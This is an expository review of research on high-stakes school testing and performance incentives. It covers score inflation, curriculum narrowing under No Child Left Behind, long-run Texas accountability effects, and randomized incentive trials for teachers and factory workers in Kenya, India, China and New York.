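State–NAEP comparisons always involve two tests with different content. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) instead compared scores on the same test from different years. A large, poor urban district had used one commercial test, which they call Test C, until 1986, then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again to 840 third graders in 36 schools.

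The table gives the median school's score in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 means the seventh month of third grade, which is the national midpoint for a test taken in spring.

| Test and year | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Test C, 1986, its last year of use | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| Test B, 1987, its first year of use | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Test B, 1990 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Test C, 1990, given by the researchers | 3.83 | 3.4 |

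Mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when Test B replaced Test C in 1987, then recovered within three years. On Test C, however, students in 1990 were about four months behind the third graders of 1986. The schools had apparently raised scores again by learning to prepare students for Test B, and no longer did whatever had prepared them for Test C. Part of the 1987 drop occurred because Test B compared students with a more recent and stronger national sample. With newer norms for Test C as well, the 1990 mathematics score on Test C is 3.7, six months below the score on Test B.

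In reading, scores on Test B never recovered, and on the newer norms the median school did about equally well on both tests in 1990. This also fits the explanation, because there was almost no gain that could have been inflated.

Low motivation is the obvious alternative explanation, since the extra tests didn't count. To check, the researchers gave about 135 students a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind. The results were within one month of the district's own results. Students therefore seem to have tried about as hard for the researchers, although practice from the first test could have hidden some loss of effort. Another group took a test that matched Test B in content but used other formats, including open-ended questions. After the researchers used data from two other districts to adjust for the harder format, these students scored seven months lower in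 mathematics and three months lower in reading than on Test B.

### What teachers do differently

*Measuring Up* sorts test preparation into seven kinds. Teaching more, working harder and working more effectively usually produce real learning, and cheating produces none. Reallocation, alignment and coaching can each produce real learning, score inflation or both.

*Reallocation* means moving teaching time toward what the test covers. Suppose eighth-grade mathematics is half algebra and half geometry, but algebra makes up 80% of the test. Teachers move lessons from geometry to algebra, and students gain 10 points in algebra and lose 4 in geometry. The test score rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2 points. On a test that weighted the two halves equally, it would rise by 3. Students did improve overall, but the first test shows more than twice the gain, and neither total shows that they got worse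 at geometry.

*Alignment* means matching lessons and tests to the state's standards. Many policymakers think it protects against score inflation, but Koretz calls it reallocation under another name. The importance of the material that loses teaching time still matters, and an aligned test still covers only a small sample. *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) therefore recommends other safeguards, including attainable targets, several measures and a larger role for professional judgment. Kentucky's test followed state standards, but Education Week (2008) reported Koretz's view that some of the most serious score inflation on record occurred there.

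*Coaching* focuses on small details of the test, such as how to eliminate wrong answers to a multiple-choice question. A student can then pick the right solution to an equation without being able to solve it. Coached students may therefore know less than their scores suggest even about the questions they answered, whereas the applicants in the vocabulary example know the words they were taught.

Reallocation and coaching require some idea of what will be on the next test. Texas published the TAAS questions after each year's test, and the next year's version looked much like the last. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *Teaching to the Test in the NCLB Era*, examined individual questions on mathematics and English tests in three states. A few of the states' standards accounted for a large share of the points year after year, while others never appeared. Students did better on questions about the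 standards that had carried more points in earlier years. Reallocation would produce this pattern, although teachers may also favour those standards because they consider them more important.

### Could the tests simply cover different things?

A state may want its students to learn things that NAEP doesn't test. If schools teach those things well, the state score will rise faster than the NAEP score, even though nothing has gone wrong. Klein and colleagues accept that diverging trends don't prove NAEP right, but they ask how much reading and mathematics in Texas could differ from the same subjects in the rest of the country.

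Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, examined individual Texas test questions to find out why scores had risen faster on TAAS than on NAEP. Some obvious differences, such as NAEP's open-ended questions and its use of calculators and rulers, did not explain the gap. Differences in skills and format together explained the extra TAAS gain in fourth grade, but not in eighth. Even in fourth grade, faster progress on the skills TAAS emphasized could mean that Texas had sensible priorities of its own, or that teachers had dropped important material because it wasn't on the test. Choosing between these explanations depends on how much the neglected material matters, which can't be determined from test scores.

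Jacob found inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. The largest comparison so far, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), uses data from 2009 to 2024 for grades 4 and 8 in reading and mathematics. It includes only periods in which a state's test stayed comparable, and its main estimates leave out the pandemic years. On average, state scores rose by 0.045 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. Since 2015 the gap has been 0.049, with state scores rising by 0.041 and NAEP scores falling by 0.008. The overall gap is a little over half of the 0.08 that earlier studies found for a few states in the 1990s and for 26 states between 2003 and 2005.

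A gap of this size is hard to detect in any one state. NAEP tests only about 1,750 students per state, grade and subject, and the typical error in a two-year NAEP trend is 0.046, as large as the average gap. The *reliability* of NAEP trends, the share of the variation between states that is not sampling error, is 0.49 for the whole period and 0.38 since 2015. The differences in Texas reading were larger, at about 0.18 or more over four years, compared with about 0.10 for the recent average gap over the same length of time.

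If the tests measured the same progress, the states that improved most on one would improve most on the other. The *true correlation* estimates how closely the two sets of trends would agree without measurement error. It is 0.47 for the whole period and 0.61 since 2015, but Reardon and colleagues also give a range of 0.6 to 0.9. The higher values allow for *linking error*. A state repeats some questions to put each year's test on the same scale, and if those questions are unrepresentative, every score in the state shifts together. Testing more students doesn't remove this error. States rarely publish the size of this error, so the researchers tried several values.

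The calculation for the years since 2015 explains the range. The correlation is the covariance of the two trends divided by the square root of the product of their true variances. Without linking error, this gives

0.00168 / √(0.00101 × 0.00746) = 0.61

If linking error accounts for 0.004 of the variance in state trends, the true variance of those trends falls to 0.00369 and the correlation rises:

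0.00168 / √(0.00100 × 0.00369) = 0.87

The average gap stays at 0.048 or 0.049 whatever value they assume. A high true correlation would weaken the idea that the tests measure different things, but it would not explain the gap, because inflation of the same size in every state would not lower the correlation. The researchers take no position on the cause.

### Lax security as a rival explanation

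In *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]* (2010), Richard Phelps accepts that scores became inflated but blames poor test security. The title refers to the 1987 finding by John Cannell, a West Virginia physician, that every state was reporting elementary test scores above the national average. Schools often ran these tests themselves, so staff could read the questions in advance, allow extra time, use the same form every year and score the answers. Phelps reanalysed Cannell's data and found no sign that states with high-stakes testing had more inflation. Only one of the tests, in Texas, carried consequences fixed by law or regulation.

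Phelps also criticizes the 1991 study because it names neither the district nor the tests, so nobody can check it. A comment in the Nonpartisan Education Review adds that the study's tests had no stakes. Koretz and colleagues describe the district's testing as "perceived as high-stakes", and the district published each school's results. The disagreement is partly about what counts as high stakes. The prospect of embarrassment in the local newspaper puts pressure on schools to raise scores, whether or not the law attaches consequences to the results. The study suggests that this pressure was enough to inflate scores, even if Phelps is right that publicity doesn't count as high stakes.

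The 1991 study has evidence about cheating that Phelps's account needs to address. If teachers had given away the questions or corrected the answer sheets, scores should have dropped on the parallel form, which had new questions and came from the researchers, but they barely changed. At least in the small group that took both forms, students seem to have been prepared for that type of test and not just for particular questions.

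The Kentucky and Texas comparisons contain no such check. Texas teachers gave TAAS to their own students, and Klein and colleagues mention documented cases of cheating in the state. A gap between two tests measures how much of a gain fails to carry over, but the gap can come from reallocation, coaching, cheating or a legitimate difference in content. These causes have different implications for the question here, because only reallocation moves effort from one part of a subject to another.

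A gap also does not mean that students learned less than they would have without the state test. Texas scores on NAEP rose about as fast as the nation's in fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics, and faster in fourth-grade mathematics. NAEP, which covers each subject more broadly, showed smaller gains than the state test, but its average scores did not fall. If Texas would otherwise have followed the national trend, the state test did not crowd out reading or mathematics as a whole. The national trend is an imperfect guide, though, because other states were also introducing tests with consequences. These comparisons also cover only reading and mathematics, so they would miss any time that schools took from history, science or art.

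## No Child Left Behind and the subjects it did not test

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, brought test-based accountability to every American state. Critics soon complained that schools were giving up history, science and art to make room for reading and mathematics. To test that complaint, researchers have looked at timetables, science scores and how the students fared as adults.

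### What the law rewarded

No Child Left Behind required states to test students in reading and mathematics every year from third to eighth grade and once in high school. Each state chose the score that counted as proficient. Schools had to make "adequate yearly progress" toward proficiency for all their students together and for groups such as black students or students from poor families. Schools that kept falling short faced sanctions, which could end in new staff or closure and were most explicit for schools that received federal money for poor students. The Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced the law in 2015, kept the annual tests but left most decisions about sanctions to the states.

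Schools faced no such consequences for social studies, art, music or physical education. The law required tests in science, but Education Week reported that schools faced no penalty for low science scores unless their state chose to add one. The federal Department of Education maintained that schools still had to teach every core subject, according to Education Week (2008).

### Hours in the school week

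*Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (Center on Education Policy, 2008) reports on a nationally representative survey of how school districts had changed the use of time in elementary schools since 2001–02. The survey ran from November 2006 to February 2007, and 349 districts answered. It found that 62% of districts had added time for English or mathematics, and 44% had also cut time from other subjects or activities. Districts that cut time for social studies cut it by an average of 76 minutes a week, or about a third, and those that cut time for science cut it by an average of 75 minutes.

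These averages leave out the districts that made no cut. Across all districts, the average loss is 27 minutes for social studies (36% of districts × 76 minutes) and 21 for science (28% × 75 minutes). By the same calculation, districts reported adding an average of about 122 minutes to English and mathematics but cutting only about 71 from everything else on the list, including art, physical education and recess. Longer school days may explain the difference, but officials may also have misremembered, since they were recalling a timetable from five years earlier.

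An earlier survey by the same organization produced a much higher figure. The Notebook's *NCLB taking a toll on arts and music education* reports that 71% of districts said they had cut at least one subject, and 22% had cut music and art. Districts are unlikely to have restored so much teaching within a year, so the answers probably depend a good deal on the wording of the question.

Neither survey can show how timetables would have changed without the law. Dee, Jacob and Schwartz (2013) tried to estimate this in *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices*. The law applied to every state at once, so they had no unaffected group for comparison. But it changed little in the many states that had already introduced similar accountability systems during the 1990s, so they compared changes in those states with changes in states that were new to accountability. This comparison should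 remove any nationwide trend toward more reading that had other causes.

Their figures also come from teachers' own answers, in four rounds of a federal survey between 1993–94 and 2007–08. But the survey asked teachers how many hours a week they taught each subject, not what effect they thought the law had. Total time for the four core subjects, about 21.8 hours a week, did not change detectably, but the way it was divided among them did.

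| Subject | Districts reporting a change | Average change in those districts (minutes a week) | Average over all districts | Estimated effect of the law (Dee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58% | +141 | +82 | +30 |
| Mathematics | 45% | +89 | +40 | +17 |
| Social studies | 36% | −76 | −27 | −25 |
| Science | 28% | −75 | −21 | −22 |

The last column shows the effect by 2008 in minutes, converted from changes in each subject's share of core time. The comparison is with a state whose own system began in 1997. The social studies estimate is clearly different from zero. The estimates for English and science are less certain, and the one for mathematics could easily be due to chance.

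The two sources give similar estimates of the teaching time lost in social studies and science. Some of this agreement is coincidence, since one source averages over all districts and the other compares states, but it makes the losses harder to dismiss as faulty memory. Each subject lost about 14% of its teaching time, though students did not necessarily learn less. In schools where more than half the students qualified for free lunches, social studies lost about 46 minutes a week, a quarter of its time.

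In one check by Dee and colleagues, the law also appeared to raise household income in the survey years. This gives cause for doubt because it suggests that the two groups of states were changing in other ways too. The results on teaching time stayed much the same when the researchers controlled for income.

Evidence on the arts is weaker. Dee and colleagues cite a 2009 Government Accountability Office study in which 90% of elementary teachers reported no change in time for arts education between 2004–05 and 2006–07. Teachers at schools that the law had identified as needing improvement were more likely to report a decline. The comparison starts two years after the law took effect, so it would have missed any earlier cuts.

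If schools cut time for science because it lacked weight in their ratings, giving it more weight should reverse the cut. In *The Relationship Between Time Allocated for Science in Elementary Schools and State Accountability Policies*, Judson (2013) sorted states into three groups by how much science scores counted in school ratings. Fourth-grade teachers were more likely to report at least four hours of science a week in states where fourth-grade science counted. Teachers in those states spent as much time on reading and mathematics as teachers elsewhere. States that chose to count science may already have cared more about it, so the difference may not be due to the ratings alone. But science is no easier to test in one state than in another, so measurability can't explain the difference.

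### More time for reading, higher scores in mathematics

In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Dee and Jacob (2011) made a similar comparison of states using scores on NAEP, the low-stakes federal test. By 2007, the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations. It had also raised some eighth-grade mathematics scores, mainly among disadvantaged students. Dee and Jacob found no evidence of a gain in fourth-grade reading.

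Reading lagged behind mathematics although most of the extra teaching time had gone to English, so hours are a poor guide to learning even within the tested subjects. Reading was no harder to measure, and both subjects had the same kind of test and the same sanctions. The most likely reason for the difference is that mathematics was easier for schools to improve, since children learn most of their mathematics at school but much of their reading and vocabulary at home.

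Dee and colleagues estimate that the law also raised annual school spending by about $570 per student, most of it for instruction and nearly all of it from states and local districts. Schools therefore did not have the fixed budget that some of the economic models assume. Their teaching hours were roughly fixed but their budgets grew, so a subject could lose time and still keep some of the other resources that help students learn it.

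Schools were not directly rewarded for better student behaviour, but it may have improved as well. Dee and colleagues combined teachers' reports of lateness, absence, apathy and similar problems into one index and found an improvement of 0.22 standard deviations, which would be a spillover. But the estimate falls to 0.02 without an adjustment for each group of states' earlier trend.

### Did lost lessons become lost learning?

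In *Building on the Basics*, Winters, Greene and Trivitt (2008) count a subject as crowded out only if students end up knowing less of it, so halving a school's science lessons would not be enough by itself. They knew of only one earlier study that had measured crowding out this way, by Brian Jacob in Chicago.

Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that Chicago teachers moved away from low-stakes subjects such as science and social studies after the city introduced its own accountability system in 1996. Yet according to Winters and colleagues, the published version of the study found that the policy raised scores in both subjects, though by less than in reading and mathematics. The Chicago scores warrant some caution because Jacob found no comparable gains on a separate low-stakes state exam, and other research found systematic manipulation of the city's high-stakes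 tests.

Winters and colleagues studied Florida, where the state graded each school from A to F, mainly on reading and mathematics. A school with fewer than 280 points got an F, and after two Fs in four years its students could use a voucher to attend another school. Florida also tested fifth graders in science, but in 2002–03 the results did not affect a school's grade. The researchers compared fifth graders in schools that had just received an F with those in other schools, controlling for the schools' points. A school with 279 points should hardly differ from one with 281 except in its grade.

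After one year, the F had raised scores by 0.17 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.09 in both reading and science, although science earned schools no points. Winters and colleagues found some evidence that the science gain came mostly from the gains in reading and mathematics. Better readers can learn more from a science textbook, but they can also understand more of the questions on a science test, so part of the gain may not reflect greater knowledge of science.

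David Figlio, an economist who had used a similar method, told Education Week (2008) that he approved of the general approach but found the conclusion "a stretch", because other factors could just as easily explain the result. Florida later added science to its school grades, so some schools may already have been preparing for the change. Students also had no fourth-grade science score, so the researchers used earlier reading and mathematics scores instead. If science in the F schools was already stronger than those scores implied, the estimate is too high.

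*Under Pressure* (Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz, 2014) reached a similar result with national data. Because states set different rules, a school in danger of failing in one state could be very similar to a school that was safe in another. The schools in danger did as well as or better than the safe ones in reading, mathematics and science on tests without stakes, and their students enjoyed learning at least as much. Dee and colleagues put the gains in reading and science at up to 0.07 standard deviations. The working paper by Reback and colleagues also found that the pressure led untenured teachers in tested grades to work longer hours, so some of the added effort did not have to come from other subjects.

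Florida schools with a D and schools in no danger of failing under the federal law still had reasons to care about their reading and mathematics scores. If every school had cut science equally, comparing them would show no effect. These studies therefore show that extra pressure on a school did not lower its science scores, but they do not show whether the system as a whole did. They also did not measure how much science the schools taught. A loss of 22 minutes a week may have been too small to affect scores, or better reading may have made up for it.

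Social studies lost at least as much time as science, and probably more in poor schools, but there is much less evidence about what students learned. The main quantitative result, the Chicago scores, covers only one city and predates the federal law. Nobody has comparable estimates for art or music, where schools seldom gave tests that could have revealed a loss.

### Students near the cutoff

The law rewarded schools for the number of students who reached the proficient score, so most changes in a student's score made no difference to the school. Suppose the cutoff is 60 and an hour of tutoring raises any student's score by one point. A student at 55 needs five hours to pass. A student at 35 needs 25 hours, and the first 24 don't help the school. Tutoring a student at 80 doesn't help the school either, because that student has already passed. If the state had rated schools on their average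 score, an hour with any of the three would have counted the same.

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, found the pattern this predicts in Chicago. After the city's 1996 reform, and again after the federal law in 2002, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably for students in the middle of the range but not for the least academically advantaged. The weakest students fell behind relative to the middle, though their scores did not generally drop. All the students took the same tests, so their progress was equally measurable, but they differed in how much a school stood to gain from a few extra points.

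The pattern varied. In the NAEP data, Dee and Jacob found fourth-grade mathematics gains at the low and high ends of the range of scores as well. This need not conflict with Neal and Schanzenbach's findings, because a state with an easy standard puts its cutoff close to its weakest students. Their own results support this explanation, since standards in Chicago differed between grades and years and the gains seem to have moved with them. States can also change which gains they reward. Florida's formula gave schools points for students who made progress, including a separate point for each percent of a school's weakest readers who improved.

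### Texas students as adults

Test scores, even from tests without stakes, only partly show whether a student is better off. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) followed almost 890,000 students who entered Texas high schools between 1995 and 1999, under the state system that was a model for the federal law. Texas rated each high school by the share of students who passed tenth-grade exams in reading, writing and mathematics. A school's rating depended on its lowest pass rate in any subject for any large enough group of students.

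A school needed a pass rate of at least 25% in 1995 to avoid the rating "Low-Performing". The state raised this minimum by five points a year, to 50% in 2000, so a school could be safe one year and in danger the next with much the same students. Some other schools were close to the higher rating "Recognized". The researchers compared students in the years when their school was near one of these cutoffs with students at the same school in safe years.

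Pressure made the most difference to students who had failed an exam in eighth grade. The table gives its effect on them.

| Outcome | School at risk of "Low-Performing" | School close to "Recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade mathematics on time | +4.7 points | No clear effect |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree by 25 | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
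| Annual earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |
| Newly placed in special education by tenth grade | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |
| Main mathematics courses passed, out of four | +0.07 | −0.11 |

Deming and colleagues explain the opposite effects by what each kind of school could do most easily. Schools at risk of the low rating were large, and only 56% of their students had passed the eighth-grade mathematics exam, so they could escape the rating only by improving results across the school. Their students took more mathematics, including courses well beyond the level of the exam, and controlling for those courses removes nearly all of the effect on degrees and earnings. The school's rating did not include college or earnings, so these gains are spillover.

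Schools close to the high rating had about half as many students per year, and 84% of those students had passed in eighth grade, so a few students could decide the rating. Texas did not count the scores of students in special education. Low-scoring students in these schools became more than twice as likely to enter special education, which also exempted them from having to pass the exam to graduate. They took less mathematics and later earned less than similar students in safe years. This is crowding out, although the schools removed students from the measure instead of moving effort to another subject.

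Both kinds of school faced the same exams, and neither was scored on students' later outcomes. Differences in measurability therefore can't explain why pressure helped weak students in one kind and harmed them in the other. Some evidence from outside Texas also supports the benefit at the bottom of the rating scale. In *School Accountability, Long-Run Criminal Activity, and Self-Sufficiency*, Eren, Figlio and colleagues found that in another Southern state, a lower rating for a school near the bottom reduced its students' involvement in crime and reliance on welfare as adults.

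Deming and colleagues compare more pressure with less inside one system, so they can't estimate the system's effect on everyone. *The Long-Run Effects of Consequential School Accountability* (Mansfield and Slichter, 2026) estimates such effects using the different dates at which states adopted accountability, mostly before the federal law. A typical system with high-stakes tests in seven grades raised students' eventual education by 0.1 years. Income rose too, but in most versions of the analysis the increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

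In an earlier version of the study, Mansfield and Slichter (2021) also looked for crowding out among adults by matching their occupations to a government database of the skills each occupation requires. If schools had taught reading and mathematics at the expense of everything else, their former students should have moved into jobs that use more of those two skills and less of others. Each year under accountability changed the use of science, creativity, critical thinking and other untested skills by at most a few thousandths of a standard deviation, in no consistent direction. This is evidence against a large shift in skills that matter for choosing a job. This method would miss most of what a student might lose from fewer history lessons, because nurses, for example, have the same occupation however much history they know.

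## Randomized trials of paying for measured results

Studies of school accountability have to estimate how schools would have done without the pressure, usually by comparing them with schools in other states or schools under less pressure. In a randomized trial, a lottery decides which schools or workers get an incentive, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. The control group gets no incentive, so its results on unrewarded goals provide a baseline for judging crowding out and spillover. Trials in Kenya, India and China gave conflicting results. A study of New York teachers had no lottery, but it helps explain why those results differ.

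### Prizes for Kenyan teachers

In 1998 the Dutch charity International Child Support offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya, chosen by lottery from 100 schools that the education ministry considered in need of help. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) compared these schools with the other 50.

The prizes, such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, were worth between 21% and 43% of a typical teacher's monthly salary. Schools could win for high average scores or for improvement on the district's government exams in seven subjects, and every teacher of grades 4 to 8 in a winning school got the same prize. A student who missed an exam counted as scoring 15 out of 100, or zero in English. Guessing on a multiple-choice exam would earn about 25, so schools gained by persuading students to turn up.

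By the second year, scores on the prize formula were 0.22 standard deviations higher in the prize schools than in the control schools. About two-thirds of this gain came from more students sitting the exams. The average exam score was 38, with a standard deviation of 12.2, and the formula counted an absent student as scoring about 12.9, averaged over the seven subjects. If an absent student instead sat the exams and scored the average, that student's contribution rose by (38 − 12.9) / 12.2 = 2.06 standard deviations. Participation rose by 7 percentage points, which accounts for 2.06 × 0.07 = 0.14 standard deviations of the gain. Better exam results account for the remaining 0.08 or so. The additional students who sat the exams were already enrolled, and the dropout rate did not change.

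The charity also gave free exams that did not count toward the prizes. In the second year these covered English and mathematics, and most questions were fill-in-the-blank rather than multiple choice. Students in the prize schools scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than the control group on the government exams, but about the same on the free ones. However, the effect on the free exams could plausibly be anywhere from −0.14 to +0.11 standard deviations, and the difference between the effects on the two sets of exams is not statistically significant.

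Teachers' behavior fits a narrow response. Headmasters in the prize schools reported more exam preparation sessions, usually held in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays. Teachers were still absent about a fifth of the time, and observers saw no change in their lessons. 75% of the teachers said the prizes had led them to assign more homework, but their students reported no more homework than students in the control schools.

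In the year after the program ended, the gain on the prize formula almost disappeared. In an early summary, which Pollock quotes in *Teaching to the Test*, Kremer wrote that test scores fell back to roughly the comparison group's level. The 2010 paper instead reports that scores on the government exams were still about 0.08 standard deviations higher, but so many students had left the sample that the result is consistent with students keeping all of the earlier gain or none of it.

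The Kenyan trial is better evidence of score inflation than of crowding out. Little of the gain appeared on the exams without prizes, which served as an audit measure of English and mathematics, but Glewwe and colleagues found no harm to any broader measure. The prizes covered all seven exam subjects, so the trial couldn't show whether teachers would neglect a subject that carried no prize.

### Bonuses for Indian teachers

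Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, could test for that kind of neglect because their bonuses covered only mathematics and language. Their trial included 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India. In 100 schools, each teacher's bonus depended on that teacher's own students. In another 100, all the teachers received the same bonus, based on the whole school. The remaining 100 were the control group.

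In the first year, the bonus in rupees was

500 × (gain in average score, in percentage points − 5)

or nothing if the gain was below 5 points. A teacher whose class improved by 12 points would earn 3,500 rupees, a little under half of a month's salary. The researchers subtracted 5 points because the first test came just after the summer holidays, when students had forgotten some of their work, and they dropped this step in the second year.

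The trial's designers tried to make the bonus hard to earn without real teaching. Outside teams gave the tests and checked each student's identity, and a student who skipped the final test was counted as having made no progress. The bonus depended on every student's gain, so teachers had no reason to concentrate on students near a cutoff.

The table shows gains over the control schools in standard deviations. The last column comes from *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan 2011), which followed half of the bonus schools for five years.

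| Subject | Bonus | One year | Two years | Five years, individual bonuses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Language | Yes | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Science | No | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Social studies | No | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Scores in science and social studies improved even though those subjects carried no bonus. Students left the bonus and control schools at similar rates, but more than half of the original students had left the sample by the fifth year, so the last column is less reliable than the others.

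### Why unrewarded subjects improved

Muralidharan and Sundararaman think students did better in science and social studies because they had become better at mathematics and, above all, reading. To test this, they predicted each student's mathematics and language scores from earlier results and family background, then measured how far the student's actual scores exceeded the predictions. Students who exceeded them by more also did better in science and social studies. After the researchers controlled for this, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference to scores in those two subjects. They conclude that the schools did nothing different in the unrewarded subjects.

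This evidence doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that teachers worked harder in every subject. One teacher usually taught a class all its subjects, so working harder all day would raise all four scores together. The calculation would then give a similar result even if better reading did nothing for science. There is also a faint sign of competition between subjects. In the second year, science scores in the bonus schools were about 0.05 standard deviations lower than the students' progress in mathematics and language would imply. That estimate is only marginally significant, but it suggests that teachers may have taken a little effort away from science, while spillover more than made up for it.

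Glewwe and colleagues raise the possibility that Indian students had simply become better at taking tests, since some of the questions were multiple-choice. But in mathematics, the bonus schools gained 4.7 percentage points on questions without answer options and 4.1 points on questions with them. In language, the gains were 2.7 and 4.2 points respectively, so test-taking technique may have helped there. Students also improved on questions that tested familiar ideas in an unfamiliar form. Special preparation is unlikely to explain the gains in science and social studies, at least in the first year, because schools heard about those tests only a week in advance.

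Both the reading explanation and the harder-work explanation require that teachers could have put in more effort. An earlier national study found that a quarter of Indian teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching. The bonuses did not improve attendance, but 64% of teachers in bonus schools said they had specially prepared students for the tests, compared with 32% in control schools, and 16% said they had held extra classes outside school hours, compared with 5%. The Kenyan homework claims are a reason for caution about such self-reports. The Indian ones deserve somewhat more trust, because interviewers asked teachers in both groups the same open questions, and the students of teachers who reported extra classes tended to gain more.

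### Speed and defects in Chinese factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) found clear crowding out among 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, China. The workers did simple jobs such as packing clocks and fitting parts into clock modules. Managers counted how many units each worker finished, but they inspected at most 5% of the products and kept no record of who had made the faulty ones.

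The experiment began with a few hours of ordinary work. Half of the workers, chosen at random, then received a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, set on average 24% above the usual output. The bonuses came to roughly 40% of base pay. The other workers received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. After about a day, the groups swapped. To measure quality, the researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every product, out of sight or after the workers had gone home, and traced each defect to a worker and an hour.

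The bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% compared with the letter alone. The average defect rate (the number of defects divided by the number possible) was 0.9% at the start, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. The difference between the letter and the bonus was just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

The paper's headline figure is much larger, a 72.4% increase in the defect rate. It comes from a calculation that uses logarithms and adjusts for differences between workers. About a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added 0.0000001 to every rate. Going from no defects to a rate of 1% then counts as a hundred-thousand-fold increase, and hours like that can dominate the average. The plain averages give a better idea of how much quality fell, although the researchers say their results don't depend on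 the size of the added number.

The loss in quality was also small compared with the gain in output. If each product could have at most one defect, a worker who made 100 products an hour with the letter would have made 98.8 good ones. With the bonus, the same worker would make 116.2 products, 114.3 of them good.

Nearly all of the effect came from workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage. The bonus raised their output by 29.0%, compared with 3.7% for workers who already earned a fixed amount per unit, known as a piece rate. In the published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) report a statistically significant loss of quality only among flat-wage workers. Piece rates may still reduce quality. Workers on them had probably adjusted to being paid for speed long before the experiment, so any resulting loss of quality would already have been present. The factories had also chosen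 how to pay their workers, so the comparison between the two kinds of pay is not randomized.

In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, two of the researchers offered a similar bonus for tasks whose quality managers could observe. They found no sign that workers traded quality for quantity. The two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but observation by managers may protect quality even when workers aren't paid for it.

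### New York teachers before tenure

New York City used to give nearly all its teachers tenure (a permanent post) after their third year. In 2009–10 the district began to consider each teacher's *value-added*, an estimate of how much the teacher had raised students' test scores, when deciding tenure, and the share receiving it fell by 30 percentage points. In *Screening with Multitasking*, Dinerstein and Opper (2023) compared teachers awaiting tenure with those who already had it, and with teachers at the same stage in earlier years.

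The new policy raised value-added by 0.019 to 0.033 standard deviations of student scores, far less than the gains in India. Teachers' effects on results that did not count toward tenure fell, including those on their students' grades, attendance and test scores in later years. The fall in later scores suggests that some of the knowledge from the extra teaching did not last. Once teachers had tenure, their value-added returned to what it would have been without the incentive.

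Following Holmstrom and Milgrom, Dinerstein and Opper say that the untargeted output falls if and only if the tasks are substitutes, meaning that effort on one makes effort on the other harder. They did not measure this effect separately, so they could use the condition to explain the fall but could not have used it to predict the fall beforehand.

They add that the same condition makes the tenure decision more accurate. In an earlier version of the paper, Dinerstein and Opper (2022) explain why, using the example of a school day with three periods. Every teacher must spend one period on the tested task and one on the untested task, and chooses how to spend the third. Suppose one teacher produces 3 units per period on the tested task and 4 on the untested one, while a colleague produces 3 and 2. Left alone, each spends the third period on the task where they produce more.

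| Teacher | Tested and untested output without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Better at the untested task | 3 and 8 | 6 and 4 |
| Better at the tested task | 6 and 2 | 6 and 2 |

If the district measured test results without warning, it would keep the second teacher, even though the first produces more in total. When the district announces the policy, the first teacher moves the spare period to the tested task and catches up. Students lose 4 units of untested output for now, but the district no longer has a reason to dismiss the better teacher.

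In New York, this response changed the tenure decision for about 4% of teachers. It raised tenured teachers' average ability on the untargeted results by 7.7% of a standard deviation and lowered their average ability on test scores by 0.76%. Dinerstein and Opper estimate that the response benefits the district overall if teachers stay 3.5 to 45 years after tenure.

### Why the results differ

Researchers measured the unrewarded results in all four studies. A science test in India is no harder to mark than a mathematics test, and the factory inspectors could count defects. Whatever the reason for leaving these results out, they had no weight in the reward, so the studies are better evidence about the effect of weight than about the effect of measurability.

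| Study | Unrewarded results | Did the tasks compete for the same hours? | How easy was the measure to game? | How long did the incentive last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glewwe and colleagues | No clear change | Little, since preparation was mostly outside school hours | Easy: exam attendance and multiple-choice technique both paid | Two years |
| Muralidharan and Sundararaman | Spillover | Little, since teachers had effort to spare | Hard: outside testers and varied questions | Three years in half of the bonus schools, five in the rest |
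| Hong and colleagues | Crowding out | Yes, since care slows each unit down | Easy: faulty units counted in full | About a day |
| Dinerstein and Opper | Crowding out | Probably, within a fixed school day | Fairly easy: one year's test scores | Until tenure, usually three years |

The incentive's duration explains little about the results. Crowding out occurred in both a one-day experiment and a policy that affected teachers for years. In India the spillover was already visible after one year, while in Kenya teachers responded more to the prize formula in the second year, as they learned how it worked.

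Ease of gaming better explains the difference between Kenya and India. Kenyan schools could raise their scores by getting more students into the exam room, whereas teachers had few shortcuts on the Indian tests. But gaming can inflate a score without harming anything else, as it seems to have done in Kenya. Ease of gaming doesn't explain why defects rose in China, unless carelessness counts as gaming, and carelessness was useful there only because it saved time.

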